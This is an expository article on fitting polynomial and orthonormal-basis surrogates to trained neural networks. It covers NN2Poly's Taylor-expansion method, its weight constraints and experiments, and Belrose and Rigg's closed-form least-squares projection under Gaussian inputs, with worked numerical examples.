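# Polynomial and Fourier surrogates of trained neural networks

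## Background: replacing a network by a formula

A trained neural network is a function. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or one row of a table, and returns one or more numbers: a predicted price, say, or a score for each of ten classes. Training sets the network's internal weights, and once training stops the function no longer changes. For a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer, about the simplest design in common use, the whole function fits on one line:

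$$f(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 .$$

The letter $W$ stands for tables of weights, and $b$ for lists of weights. The activation function $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each hidden unit separately. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

So a network already has an explicit formula, only a nearly unreadable one. With a hundred hidden units, every input enters a hundred nonlinear terms at once, and a reader cannot tell from the weights whether the output rises with the third input, or whether the third input matters only in combination with the fifth. A *surrogate* (engineers also say *metamodel*) is a second, simpler formula that an analyst fits to the network's outputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, gives the general recipe. Call the network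 the teacher $h$, pick a class $\mathcal{G}$ of simple models, and solve

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g,h) + \lambda R(g),$$

where $L$ measures how far $g$ disagrees with the network, $R$ penalises complexity, and $\lambda$ sets the rate of exchange between the two. In polynomial surrogates the limit on complexity is usually a cap on the degree or on the number of terms.

This expression does not include the real-world quantity that the network predicts. A surrogate is fitted to the network and only indirectly to the data, so it can match the network closely and still predict the data less accurately. On a data set of medical insurance costs, *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a linear surrogate that matched a network with a score of 0.9186 but did worse than the network on the true costs. The small part of the network's behavior that the surrogate missed contained whatever the network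 had learned beyond a linear rule. A surrogate of an inaccurate network should also reproduce its mistakes, because the analyst wants to understand those too.

### Monomials, degree and the number of terms

A polynomial is a sum of terms, each of which is a product of inputs multiplied by a fixed number. The product is a *monomial* and the number is its *coefficient*. In $3x_1^2x_2x_4$, the coefficient is 3 and the monomial has degree 4, because $x_1$ counts twice. The degree of a polynomial is the largest degree among its terms. In a polynomial of degree 1, each input has a separate effect on the output. An interaction, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another, requires degree at least 2. The term $x_2x_4$ is an interaction, but $x_1^2$ is a curve in a single input.

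Coefficients are the attraction of polynomials. If a surrogate contains $0.5\,x_2x_4$, then each extra unit of $x_4$ adds 0.5 to the slope of the output in $x_2$, and anyone can read that off. The difficulty is how many coefficients there are. With $p$ inputs there are $\binom{p+T-1}{T}$ monomials of degree exactly $T$, and adding these up from degree 0 to degree $Q$ gives

$$N_{p,Q} = \binom{p+Q}{Q}.$$

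*NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) derives a polynomial from a network's weights by Taylor expansion. It uses a forestry data set that describes each patch of Colorado woodland by 54 variables. A polynomial in 54 inputs has 55 terms at degree 1, one for each input plus a constant. At degree 2 it has 1,540, of which 1,431 are products of two different inputs. At degree 3 it has 29,260, and at degree 4 it would have 424,270. Images produce many more terms. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, which gives 308,505 terms at degree 2 and about 81 million at degree 3.

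An ordinary least-squares fit needs at least as many queries to the network as there are coefficients, and people learn little from a list of 29,260 numbers, even if a computer can produce it easily. A polynomial surrogate is therefore useful only if a low degree suffices, most coefficients are close to zero (the surrogate is then *sparse*), or a further step condenses the coefficients into a few patterns.

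### Fidelity and the input distribution

The survey separates surrogates with good empirical fidelity from those that satisfy $g(x) = h(x)$ for every $x$ in the domain of interest. For a polynomial and an ordinary network the strict standard is normally out of reach. A ReLU network has kinks, and no polynomial has a kink. (When the possible inputs are finite in number the obstacle disappears, because a polynomial with enough terms can pass through every point.) What remains is to measure how close the match is, and the usual yardstick is

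$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var} f(x)} .$$

The fraction on the right is the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU), which is the surrogate's average squared error divided by the variance of the network's output. An $R^2$ of 0.95 is equivalent to an FVU of 0.05.

The average $\mathbb{E}$ and the variance are both taken over an input distribution that someone has to choose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats explanations in general as surrogate models and defines the system under study as a network paired with an input distribution. A one-line example shows how much the choice of distribution matters.

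Let the "network" be $f(x) = x^2$, with a single input, and let the surrogate be a straight line. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, start from the textbook solution for the best linear fit, which for one input reads

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}[f(x),x]}{\operatorname{Var}[x]}, \qquad \text{intercept} = \mathbb{E}[f(x)] - \text{slope}\cdot\mathbb{E}[x].$$

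How well a straight line fits $x^2$ depends on the distribution of $x$. If $x$ follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, then the covariance of $x^2$ and $x$ is $\mathbb{E}[x^3]$, which is zero by symmetry. The best line is therefore flat, at height 1, and its $R^2$ is 0. If $x$ is instead uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the covariance is $\frac14 - \frac13\cdot\frac12 = \frac1{12}$. The variance of $x$ is also $\frac1{12}$, so the slope is 1 and the best line is $x - \frac16$. This line accounts for $\frac1{12}$ of a total variance of $\frac4{45}$, which makes $R^2 = \frac{15}{16}$, or about 94%.

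Carrying a surrogate from one distribution to another can be worse than having none. If an analyst fits the line $x - \frac16$ on the unit interval and then applies it to standard normal inputs, its mean squared error is about 4.36, while the variance of $x^2$ is only 2. The $R^2$ comes out at roughly −1.18, and a constant would have done better. (The reading of $R^2$ as a "share" of variance holds for the best fit on the distribution in question, and a misplaced surrogate can push it below zero.)

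Even where the 94% is valid, it is an average and guarantees little about the line's other properties. The line $x - \frac16$ is negative for every $x$ below $\frac16$, though a square is never negative, and it crosses zero at $x = \frac16$, where the function does not.

A quadratic surrogate would have recovered $x^2$ exactly under either distribution. The choice of inputs matters because the surrogate is too simple to be accurate everywhere, so the inputs determine where the errors fall. Belrose and Rigg chose the normal distribution with a given mean and covariance because, of all distributions with that mean and covariance, it requires the fewest assumptions about the data. They wanted to learn about the network rather than its training set. An analyst who cares how a network behaves on real photographs might reasonably choose a different distribution.

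### Orthonormal bases

The same example shows that the size of a monomial's coefficient does not measure how much that term contributes. The function $x^2$ has coefficient 0 on $x$ and coefficient 1 on $x^2$, yet on the unit interval a multiple of $x$ plus a constant captures 94% of its variance. This is because $x$ and $x^2$ have a correlation of about 0.97 on that interval, so either one can account for most of the variance in the other.

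An *orthonormal basis* removes the overlap. It is a set of building-block functions $\psi_0, \psi_1, \psi_2, \dots$ for which the average of $\psi_i(x)\psi_j(x)$ over the input distribution is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The first block, $\psi_0$, is the constant 1. It follows that every other block has mean 0 and variance 1 and that no two of them correlate. Write the surrogate as $g = \sum_i w_i\psi_i$. Its mean is $w_0$. To get its variance, square the sum, take the average and subtract $w_0^2$. Every cross-term contains an average $\mathbb{E}[\psi_i\psi_j]$ with $i \neq j$ and vanishes, and every squared term contributes just $w_i^2$, so that

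$$\operatorname{Var} g = \sum_{i \ge 1} w_i^2 .$$

The squared coefficients now add up to the variance. Dropping a block raises the mean squared error by exactly its squared coefficient and does not change the best coefficients for the other blocks, which is not true of monomials.

Which polynomials qualify depends, again, on the inputs. Exenberger, Ranftl and Peharz (2026), in *Deep Polynomial Chaos Expansion*, list the standard pairs, among them Hermite polynomials for normal inputs and Legendre polynomials for uniform ones. For a standard normal input the first three blocks are $1$, $x$ and $(x^2-1)/\sqrt2$, and

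$$x^2 = 1 + 0\cdot x + \sqrt2\cdot\frac{x^2-1}{\sqrt2},$$

so the whole variance, $(\sqrt2)^2 = 2$, sits at degree 2. On the unit interval the blocks are $1$, $\sqrt3\,(2x-1)$ and $\sqrt5\,(6x^2-6x+1)$. The squared coefficients of $x^2$ are then $\frac{15}{180}$ at degree 1 and $\frac{1}{180}$ at degree 2, which gives the fifteen-sixteenths over again without any fitting. A claim such as "this network is mostly linear" is thus a claim about the network and the input distribution together.

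With several inputs, the building blocks are products of one-variable blocks. They stay orthonormal if the inputs are independent, which holds for many engineering simulations but not for neighbouring pixels. A surrogate in this form is a *polynomial chaos expansion*, and grouping its squared coefficients by the inputs they involve yields Sobol indices, the shares of variance due to single inputs and to interactions. If the inputs are yes-or-no masks, all equally likely, parity functions replace the polynomials and their weights are Boolean Fourier coefficients. Adding terms of ever higher degree does not drive the error to zero under every distribution. *On the convergence of generalized polynomial chaos expansions* (Ernst, Mugler and colleagues, 2012) links convergence to the moment problem, the question of whether the averages of $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and so on fully determine the distribution.

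### Three meanings of "spectral"

The word *spectral* appears often in this literature, with three meanings. In signal processing, a function's spectrum is how much of each frequency it contains when written as a sum of sines and cosines. "Spectral bias", the tendency of networks to learn slow variation before fast, uses the word in this sense.

Numerical analysts also use the term "spectral methods" for expansions in orthogonal polynomials, such as polynomial chaos, which order terms by degree rather than frequency. These expansions are similar to Fourier analysis because sines and cosines, after scaling, form an orthonormal basis for inputs distributed uniformly over a full period. With either basis normalized, the squared coefficients of the nonconstant terms add up to the function's variance.

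In linear algebra the spectrum of a matrix is its set of eigenvalues. The quadratic part of a surrogate has such a matrix, which holds the coefficients of all the products $x_ix_j$, and the "spectral decomposition" in Belrose and Rigg's work means finding its eigenvectors. Take the single interaction $x_1x_2$. Its matrix has eigenvalues $\frac12$ and $-\frac12$, and the decomposition amounts to the identity

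$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac12\Big(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2 - \tfrac12\Big(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2 .$$

A product of two inputs has become a difference of two squares along new directions. This operation rearranges a polynomial the analyst already has, whereas the other two operations produce the expansion.

### Polynomial by design, and formulas for a single input

Some networks need no surrogate because they are already polynomials. Belrose and Rigg describe the bilinear layer, which computes two linear functions of the input and multiplies them element by element. Each output is exactly quadratic in the input, and a stack of $k$ such layers is a polynomial of degree up to $2^k$. Exenberger and colleagues arrange orthonormal polynomials in layers of sums and products and train the result directly on physical simulations with up to thousands of inputs. In these designs the polynomial is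 the model, so there is no surrogate whose fidelity needs checking. But developers have to choose such an architecture before training, and most of the networks that people want explained have other architectures.

A surrogate made after training leaves the network unchanged but loses some accuracy. The two approaches overlap a little. Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2024) point out in *nn2poly* that their conversion of a finished network works only if training kept the network's weights within certain limits.

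A surrogate may also need to hold across a whole input distribution or only near one input. LIME, a widely used explanation method, fits a simple model around a single prediction. *REALM* (2026) explains that a ReLU network divides the input space into flat-sided cells and is exactly linear, up to a constant, inside each one. Its local formulas are therefore exact and need no fitting. However, the number of cells grows rapidly with depth, nearly every input may end up with its own formula, and the formulas are hard to compare across inputs.

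A single ReLU unit shows how a local linear fit differs from a fit over the whole input distribution. The unit's local slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Under standard normal inputs, the best line over the whole distribution has slope $\frac12$, the average of the two local slopes, and an $R^2$ of about 73%. The local slope gives the effect of a small change to a particular input. The slope of $\frac12$ better summarizes how the output tends to vary across the population of inputs, but the unit does not have that slope at any input.

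### Early history

Polynomial expansions of this kind are older than neural networks. Norbert Wiener introduced polynomial chaos for normally distributed inputs in 1938 ("chaos" meant randomness), and Xiu and Karniadakis extended it to many other distributions in 2002. Gallant and White (1988), in *There Exists a Neural Network That Does Not Make Avoidable Mistakes*, showed that networks with one hidden layer include Fourier series as a special case, and can therefore approximate any square-integrable function as closely as one likes, given enough hidden units. According to Rohani, Chen and Manry (1992), in *Neural subnet design by direct polynomial mapping*, Mu-Song Chen and Michael Manry showed in 1990 that perceptrons can form products of any number of inputs, which amounts to a constructive proof that they can approximate any continuous function. Chen and Manry (1991), in *Power series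 analyses of back-propagation neural networks*, modelled each hidden unit of a trained network as a power series in its summed input and worked out the degree of the overall polynomial. They proposed pruning any unit whose series was constant or linear, and tested their approach on two networks for nonlinear filtering. Chen and Manry (1993), in *Conventional modeling of the multilayer perceptron using polynomial basis functions*, wrote the output of several trained networks as polynomials in the inputs. These have the same form as a Volterra filter, a classical polynomial model of signals. As Morala and colleagues note, Chen and Manry found the coefficients of their power series by least squares, whereas NN2Poly computes its coefficients directly from the weights and the derivatives of the activation function.

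## Taylor expansion from the weights

NN2Poly works from the weights alone and never queries the network. A weighted sum of polynomials is again a polynomial, so the linear part of each layer causes no difficulty. The activation function $g$ is the only obstacle, and close to zero a smooth activation function is nearly a polynomial too. Its Taylor series around zero is

$$g(u) = g(0) + g'(0)\,u + \frac{g''(0)}{2!}u^2 + \frac{g'''(0)}{3!}u^3 + \dots,$$

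and cutting the series off after order $q$ leaves a polynomial of degree $q$. Morala and colleagues put such a truncated series in place of every activation function and multiply everything out, layer by layer, until they reach the output.

### One neuron by hand

Take a hidden unit with two inputs and no bias, whose activation is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The weighted sum that enters the activation function is the unit's *pre-activation*, here $u = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$. To third order, $\tanh u \approx u - u^3/3$. Cubing $u$ and collecting terms gives

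$$\tanh(0.5x_1+0.5x_2) \approx 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - \tfrac{1}{24}x_1^3 - \tfrac18x_1^2x_2 - \tfrac18x_1x_2^2 - \tfrac{1}{24}x_2^3 .$$

When both inputs are 0.5, the polynomial gives 0.458 and the unit gives 0.462. When both are 1, the values are 0.667 and 0.762.

The product $x_1x_2$ is missing because tanh is an odd function, so its series has no square term. Adding a bias introduces the product. If $u = b + 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, then $u^3$ contains $1.5\,b\,x_1x_2$, and the series term $-u^3/3$ adds $-0.5\,b\,x_1x_2$ to the polynomial. A tanh network can therefore represent a pairwise interaction through biases and cubic terms.

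### From one layer to the next

If this unit's output feeds a second tanh unit through a weight of 1, the second unit's output is roughly $P - P^3/3$, where $P$ is the polynomial above. The remaining step is to expand $P^3$ and collect like terms.

$P$ itself contributes $-\frac18$ to the new coefficient of $x_1^2x_2$. The rest comes from $P^3$, by taking the $x_1$ term from two of the three factors and the $x_2$ term from the third. There are three ways to do this, and each contributes $0.5^3$. Multiplying their sum by $-\frac13$ gives another $-\frac18$, so the new coefficient is $-\frac14$.

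Morala and colleagues organize this search with *multiset partitions*. A multiset is a collection in which repeats count but order does not, so $x_1^2x_2$ corresponds to $\{1,1,2\}$. Each way of splitting the multiset into groups corresponds to a product of terms from the previous layer. Here there are four: the unsplit $\{1,1,2\}$, the full split $\{1\},\{1\},\{2\}$, and the two-group splits $\{1,1\},\{2\}$ and $\{1,2\},\{1\}$. The two-group splits contribute nothing in this example because they need the square term that tanh lacks. For a general activation function, the new coefficient of the monomial with multiset $M$ is

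$$\beta_M^{\text{new}} = \sum_{n=0}^{q}\frac{g^{(n)}(0)}{n!}\sum_{\text{products giving } M}\frac{n!}{n_1!\,n_2!\cdots}\prod_k \big(\beta_k^{\text{old}}\big)^{n_k}.$$

The inner sum runs over all ways to obtain $M$ by multiplying $n$ old terms, and $n_k$ counts how often old term $k$ appears in the product. The old constant term may appear any number of times, since it adds no variables.

Listing the partitions of a large multiset is slow, but many multisets share a pattern. Relabeling the 11 partitions of $\{1,1,2,3\}$ gives those of $\{2,3,3,5\}$, so the algorithm computes the partitions once per pattern and reuses them. With 54 inputs, the 27,720 monomials of degree exactly 3 have only three patterns: a cube, a square times another input, and a product of three different inputs.

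### Degree growth and the cap

In the two-unit example, cubing a cubic gives degree 9. Each further layer multiplies the degree. A network with four hidden layers, all expanded to order 3, yields a polynomial of degree $3^4 = 81$, which would have about 35 million terms for five inputs. Morala and colleagues therefore set a maximum total degree, usually 2 or 3, and drop all higher-degree terms at every layer.

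The cap removes the high-degree part of the polynomial without changing the coefficients it keeps. Multiplying terms can only raise the degree or leave it the same, so a term that exceeds the cap in an early layer can never contribute to a permitted term later. Much of the removed part would have been wrong anyway. In the two-unit example, the uncapped polynomial has coefficient $\frac13$ on $u^5$, but the true series of $\tanh(\tanh u)$ has $\frac35$, because cutting each activation off at order 3 removed some of the contributions.

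Truncating a Taylor expansion leaves the remaining coefficients unchanged, so they do not make up for the dropped terms. Belrose and Rigg choose coefficients by least squares, which does adjust them. For example, over the interval from −1 to 1, the least-squares line through tanh has a slope of about 0.84, while the Taylor polynomial of degree 1 has slope 1.

In *Neural Network Weights Transformation into Polynomial Coefficients*, the manual of the R package nn2poly, Morala and Ucar set the default expansion order to 8 and the default cap to 2. Orders above the cap contribute only through constants in the pre-activations. A unit with a bias has such a constant, so a product of eight factors can include six copies of it and two inputs, which gives a quadratic term.

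### Where the series fails

A power series converges only within a certain distance of its center. For tanh the distance is $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$, because tanh divides by the hyperbolic cosine, which is zero at the imaginary number $i\pi/2$. Nothing unusual happens to tanh at 1.57 on the ordinary number line, but beyond that point additional terms make the approximation worse:

| Order | $u = 0.5$ | $u = 1$ | $u = 2$ |
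|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.458 | 0.667 | −0.667 |
| 5 | 0.463 | 0.800 | 3.600 |
| 7 | 0.462 | 0.746 | −3.308 |
| True tanh | 0.462 | 0.762 | 0.964 |

Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a mathematical framework to inform Neural Network modelling via Polynomial Regression*, found this problem in an earlier version of the method, for networks with one hidden layer. They trained networks on simulated polynomial data, with 500 runs for each combination of settings. The polynomial and the network gave almost identical predictions when the pre-activations stayed near zero, but the polynomial failed when many of them fell outside the valid range. Two training runs on the same data could differ in this respect because they ended with different weights. Raising the order from 3 to 7 lowered the average error slightly but made the errors vary much more between runs.

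Among the activation functions, softplus, $\ln(1+e^u)$, a smooth approximation of ReLU, gave the lowest errors, and tanh gave the highest. This is consistent with how far their Taylor series converge. The series for softplus and for the sigmoid (an S-curve from 0 to 1) converge out to $\pi$, twice as far as the series for tanh.

The method cannot handle ReLU, which has no derivative at zero. Moving the center of the expansion does not help, because the series is $u$ when centered to the right of zero and 0 when centered to the left, and neither contains the kink. All the higher derivatives are also zero, so the expansion could never produce an interaction. The R package therefore rejects ReLU networks, which is a serious restriction given how common they are, though Belrose and Rigg's least-squares method can handle them.

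### Limiting the weights during training

To keep pre-activations small, Morala and colleagues restrict the weights. They rescale each input to lie between −1 and 1 and require the absolute values of each hidden unit's weights, bias included, to add up to 1. This sum is the *ℓ1 norm* of the weights. The pre-activation then satisfies

$$|u| \le \sum_i |w_i|\,|x_i| \le \sum_i |w_i| = 1,$$

which lies safely within $\pi/2$. Because tanh maps the interval from −1 to 1 into itself, the same bound holds in the next layer, and so on through the network. If the output is a plain weighted sum, its weights need no limit, because there is no activation function to expand.

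The nn2poly paper by Morala and colleagues relaxes the requirement to a sum of at most 1. After every training batch, the software scales down the weights of any hidden unit whose weight norm exceeds 1. It also offers a limit on the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights, but this gives a much weaker guarantee because pre-activations can be as large as $\sqrt{p+1}$ with $p$ inputs and a bias. That bound exceeds $\pi/2$ with only two inputs and reaches 7.4 with 54.

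The ℓ1 limit slows learning. In an example from the package paper, the loss of a constrained network stayed flat for about the first 200 of 900 passes through the training data before it began to fall. One reason is that the hidden layers cannot magnify differences between inputs. Under the limit, a hidden unit's pre-activation cannot change by more than the largest change among its inputs, and tanh never magnifies a change. All the steepness of the function therefore has to come from the output weights.

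Retraining a network under the limit also has a less visible drawback, in that the resulting polynomial describes the retrained network, which may compute something different from the original. For a network already in use, the practical course is to check its pre-activations before trusting the expansion, and Morala and Ucar supply a plot for this.

### Recovering a known polynomial

In their first demonstration, Morala and colleagues generated 500 data points from $4X_1 - 3X_2X_3$ plus a little noise, with standard normal inputs. They trained two networks on these data, each with three hidden layers of 100 tanh units, one with the ℓ1 limit and one without. The polynomial, capped at degree 3, closely matched the constrained network but was clearly a poor match for the unconstrained one, whose pre-activations spread out further in the deeper layers.

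They then trained ten constrained networks and averaged the coefficients. The two largest belonged to $x_2x_3$ and $x_1$, the terms that had generated the data. The interaction ranked first, although its original coefficient was 3 and that of $X_1$ was 4, because the inputs had been rescaled. Five hundred normal draws span roughly −3 to 3, so rescaling each input to the interval from −1 to 1 multiplies the coefficient of $X_1$ by about 3 and that of $X_2X_3$ by about 9. The coefficients become about 12 and 27, before both are divided by the same factor to rescale the output. The ranking therefore depends on the units, and $4X_1$ contributes more variance than $3X_2X_3$.

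A broader simulation used networks with one to seven hidden layers and random quadratic targets in five inputs. For tanh, the mismatch between polynomial and network was small but grew with depth. For softplus and sigmoid, it shrank with depth, but those networks had trouble fitting the data at all. Mean squared error makes a surrogate look too good in that situation, because a network whose output hardly varies is easy to imitate. Dividing by the output's variance, as $R^2$ does, would have revealed the problem. Similarly, Morala and colleagues found that the polynomial matches a randomly initialized constrained network perfectly, but a network that has learned something is a harder test.

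Good agreement on predictions does not guarantee stable coefficients either. In earlier work on networks with one hidden layer, Morala and colleagues trained four networks on the same data, changing only the random seed. All four polynomials had acceptable accuracy, but their coefficients differed from one another and were far from those of the quadratic that generated the data. The four surfaces looked alike within the range of the data but diverged outside it. An ordinary polynomial regression fitted directly to the data came much closer to the true coefficients. Someone who wants the law behind the data, and has reason to think it is a polynomial, would do better to fit one directly than to train a network first.

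### House prices and forest types

The Boston Housing data set covers 506 districts in the Boston area in the 1970s, with 13 variables for predicting the median house value. Morala and colleagues trained ten constrained networks on it, again with three hidden layers of 100 tanh units, and capped the polynomials at degree 3. A scatter plot of polynomial against network predictions shows points close to the diagonal, but the paper reports no numerical measure of fidelity here. The four most important variables were the percentage of lower-status residents, the number of rooms, the crime rate and the distance to employment centers. Only the number of rooms had a positive sign. These signs are plausible for house prices, but they are weak evidence for the surrogate, since a plain linear regression on the data might well produce them too.

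Covertype, the Colorado forestry data set with 54 inputs, is a stronger test because the paper counts how often the polynomials and the network agree. The task is to assign each of 581,012 patches of land to one of seven forest types. Morala and colleagues trained a tanh network of the same shape on 80% of the patches and derived seven polynomials, one for each type's score. On the remaining patches, they compared the type with the highest polynomial score to the network's choice.

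At degree 1, the surrogate's prediction matched the network's on 115,438 of 116,202 patches, or 99.34%. (The paper's text labels two different figures as degree 2, but its cross-tabulation of predictions shows that this one is for degree 1.) Agreement was practically the same at degree 2 and fell to 95.3% at degree 3. Always predicting "lodgepole pine" would have matched the network 51% of the time.

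The network classified only 71.7% of the test patches correctly, and the polynomial reproduces nearly all its mistakes. Their agreement also shows that the network, despite its three hidden layers, classifies patches almost exactly as a linear formula would.

The drop at degree 3 is harder to explain. The squared error in the scores rose by a factor of about 10 to 12 for six of the seven types, and by a factor of 4 for lodgepole pine. Morala and colleagues point to high-order errors, which grow outside the valid range. The degree cap can also increase the error inside that range. Consider a chain of three tanh units with weights of 1. Its polynomial is $u$ when capped at degree 1 and $u - u^3$ when capped at degree 3. At $u = 1$ the chain returns about 0.57, while the polynomials return 1 and 0, so the cubic is less accurate even though every pre-activation is within the limit. The ℓ1 limit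 keeps the expansion of each activation function valid, but the capped composition of several can still be inaccurate.

Still, the cubic's squared error in that chain is only 1.7 times the linear one's, far short of a tenfold rise. Faulty software is another possible cause. In July 2026 IBiDat, the data-science institute in Madrid that maintains nn2poly, released version 1.0.0, which corrected a long-standing bug that "caused wrong results in some high-order monomials". The release also fixed how the polynomial's order passes from layer to layer. IBiDat does not connect either bug with the Covertype experiment, which predates the release by several years. Until someone repeats the experiment with the corrected code, the 95.3% is doubtful evidence of what cubic terms can do.

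The coefficients were partly consistent with where the trees grow. Elevation had the largest coefficient for spruce and fir, which grow high in the mountains. Lodgepole pine, which grows from the coast to subalpine slopes, was the only type without elevation among its ten largest coefficients. Aspen's elevation coefficient was negative, although aspen is typical of high plains and mountains. The network never predicted aspen, and it classified 1,872 of the 1,960 aspen patches in the test set as lodgepole pine. Morala and colleagues conclude that the network had not learned what distinguishes aspen and that an expert could detect this from the coefficient.

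That conclusion is reasonable, but the coefficient alone is weak evidence for it. A softmax function turns the seven scores into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A negative elevation coefficient therefore doesn't make aspen less likely at higher elevations unless the competing types have larger coefficients. To interpret one class, a reader has to compare its polynomial with the other six. A table of predictions would also have revealed the missing class sooner.

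### Uses and extensions since 2024

The R package appeared in January 2024 and accepts networks from the Keras and Torch libraries, or plain lists of weight matrices. In the paper describing it, Morala and colleagues trained a constrained network on data from $2 - 2X_1 + 5X_2X_3 + 3X_4$, with a fifth input that had no effect. The network had 10,501 parameters, and the cubic polynomial derived from it had 56 coefficients. The coefficient of $x_2x_3$ was strongly positive, and those of $x_1$ and $x_4$ had the correct signs. A few third-degree terms absent from the target, such as $x_2x_3x_4$, also received some weight. Morala and colleagues attribute them to spurious relationships the network had learned.

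They explained the same network with several established tools for comparison. LIME gave very small values to $x_2$ and $x_3$, the interacting pair. SHAP, which divides each prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory, gave some extreme values for those two inputs, which were only a hint of an interaction. A method based on the network's partial derivatives showed that both inputs mattered but did not isolate their joint effect. As used here, all these tools report one value per input, so they cannot show an interaction separately. The test also favors NN2Poly, since the target was itself a low-degree polynomial. In a second example, with four body measurements of three penguin species, the polynomial and the network gave the same prediction for all 83 test birds.

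Adoption of nn2poly seems modest so far. R Observatory, which tracks R packages, lists no other package that depends on it. The current development version lets users expand an activation function around any point they choose instead of zero. This could help where pre-activations cluster away from zero, as they may after a sigmoid layer because its outputs are all positive.

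## Least-squares projection under Gaussian inputs

A Taylor polynomial matches a function's value and derivatives at one point. A *projection* minimizes the average squared error over a whole input distribution, so its coefficients depend on how widely the inputs spread. For tanh, the Taylor line at zero always has slope 1. If the inputs are normal with mean 0, the least-squares line has slope 0.99 at a standard deviation of 0.1, about 0.61 at 1, and 0.08 at 10. For a smooth function, Taylor expansion is the limit of projection as the distribution narrows to a point. Projection does not need derivatives at any particular point, so it can handle ReLU.

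Fitting a surrogate by least squares would normally require querying the network at thousands of inputs. Belrose and Rigg instead compute the necessary averages directly from the weights. Their method applies to networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs.

### The linear surrogate

Let $f(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, and let the inputs have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Ordinary least squares gives the best linear surrogate $g(x) = Bx + a$:

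$$B = \operatorname{Cov}[f(x),x]\,\Sigma^{-1}, \qquad a = \mathbb{E}[f(x)] - B\mu .$$

This is the one-input formula for slope and intercept, with matrices in place of numbers. The two remaining unknowns are the mean output and the covariance of the output with the inputs.

The pre-activations $y = W_1x+b_1$ are weighted sums of jointly normal variables, and such sums are normal too. Write $m_i$ and $s_i$ for the mean and standard deviation of $y_i$, which follow from the weights, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. The mean of $\phi(y_i)$ is then an integral over a single bell curve. For ReLU it equals

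$$m_i\,\Phi(m_i/s_i) + s_i\,p(m_i/s_i),$$

where $p$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, also has an exact formula. For other activation functions, Belrose and Rigg use Gauss–Hermite quadrature, which replaces the integral with a weighted sum over a few well-chosen points.

The covariance comes from Stein's lemma. The normal density satisfies $p'(z) = -z\,p(z)$, so integration by parts gives

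$$\mathbb{E}[z\,h(z)] = -\int h(z)\,p'(z)\,dz = \int h'(z)\,p(z)\,dz = \mathbb{E}[h'(z)]$$

for any reasonably well-behaved $h$. A kink does no harm, because it affects the derivative at only one point. To apply the lemma, split the input $x_j$ into a multiple of $y_i$ plus a remainder that is independent of $y_i$. The remainder has no covariance with $\phi(y_i)$, and the lemma takes care of the rest:

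$$\operatorname{Cov}[\phi(y_i),x_j] = \mathbb{E}[\phi'(y_i)]\,\operatorname{Cov}[y_i,x_j].$$

(Belrose and Rigg print $\mathbb{E}[\phi(y_i)x_j]$ on the left, which is correct when $x_j$ has mean zero. In general that expression also includes the product of the two means.)

Collecting these covariances over all units gives $\operatorname{Cov}[f(x),x] = W_2DW_1\Sigma$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the averages $\mathbb{E}[\phi'(y_i)]$. The factor $\Sigma$ then cancels against $\Sigma^{-1}$, leaving

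$$B = W_2\,D\,W_1 .$$

The surrogate thus replaces every activation function with a straight line that has the unit's average slope. For ReLU, the slope is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not, so the average is the probability that the unit is active, $\Phi(m_i/s_i)$.

For the network $f = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+\sqrt2)$ with independent standard normal inputs, the first unit is active half the time. The second unit's pre-activation has mean and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so the unit is active with probability $\Phi(1) \approx 0.841$. The surrogate's slope is $2(0.5) - 0.841 = 0.159$ in $x_1$ and $-0.841$ in $x_2$. The network's local slope in $x_1$ is 2, 1, 0 or −1, and 0.159 is the average of these values over the input distribution.

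### One ReLU unit and its Hermite expansion

Higher degrees are easiest to see with a single ReLU unit and a standard normal input. The Hermite polynomials begin

$$He_0=1,\quad He_1=x,\quad He_2=x^2-1,\quad He_3=x^3-3x,\quad He_4=x^4-6x^2+3,$$

and $He_k$ has an average square of $k!$. Dividing by $\sqrt{k!}$ yields the orthonormal building blocks for normal inputs. The expansion of an activation function is

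$$\phi(x) = \sum_{k\ge0}\frac{c_k}{k!}He_k(x),\qquad c_k = \mathbb{E}[\phi(x)He_k(x)],$$

and cutting it off at any degree leaves the best polynomial of that degree. The term of degree $k$ contributes $c_k^2/k!$ to the variance.

For ReLU, $c_0 = 1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$ is the mean output and $c_1 = \frac12$ is the average slope. The next coefficient is

$$c_2 = \mathbb{E}[x^2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)] - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(x)] \approx 0.798 - 0.399 = 0.399 .$$

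The best quadratic is therefore

$$0.399 + 0.5x + \tfrac{0.399}{2}(x^2-1) \approx 0.199 + 0.5x + 0.199x^2 .$$

The unit's output has variance $\frac12 - \frac1{2\pi} \approx 0.3408$, which the terms share out as follows:

| Degree | $c_k$ | Variance contributed | $R^2$ up to this degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.2500 | 73.3% |
| 2 | 0.399 | 0.0796 | 96.7% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 96.7% |
| 4 | −0.399 | 0.0066 | 98.6% |
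| 5 | 0 | 0 | 98.6% |
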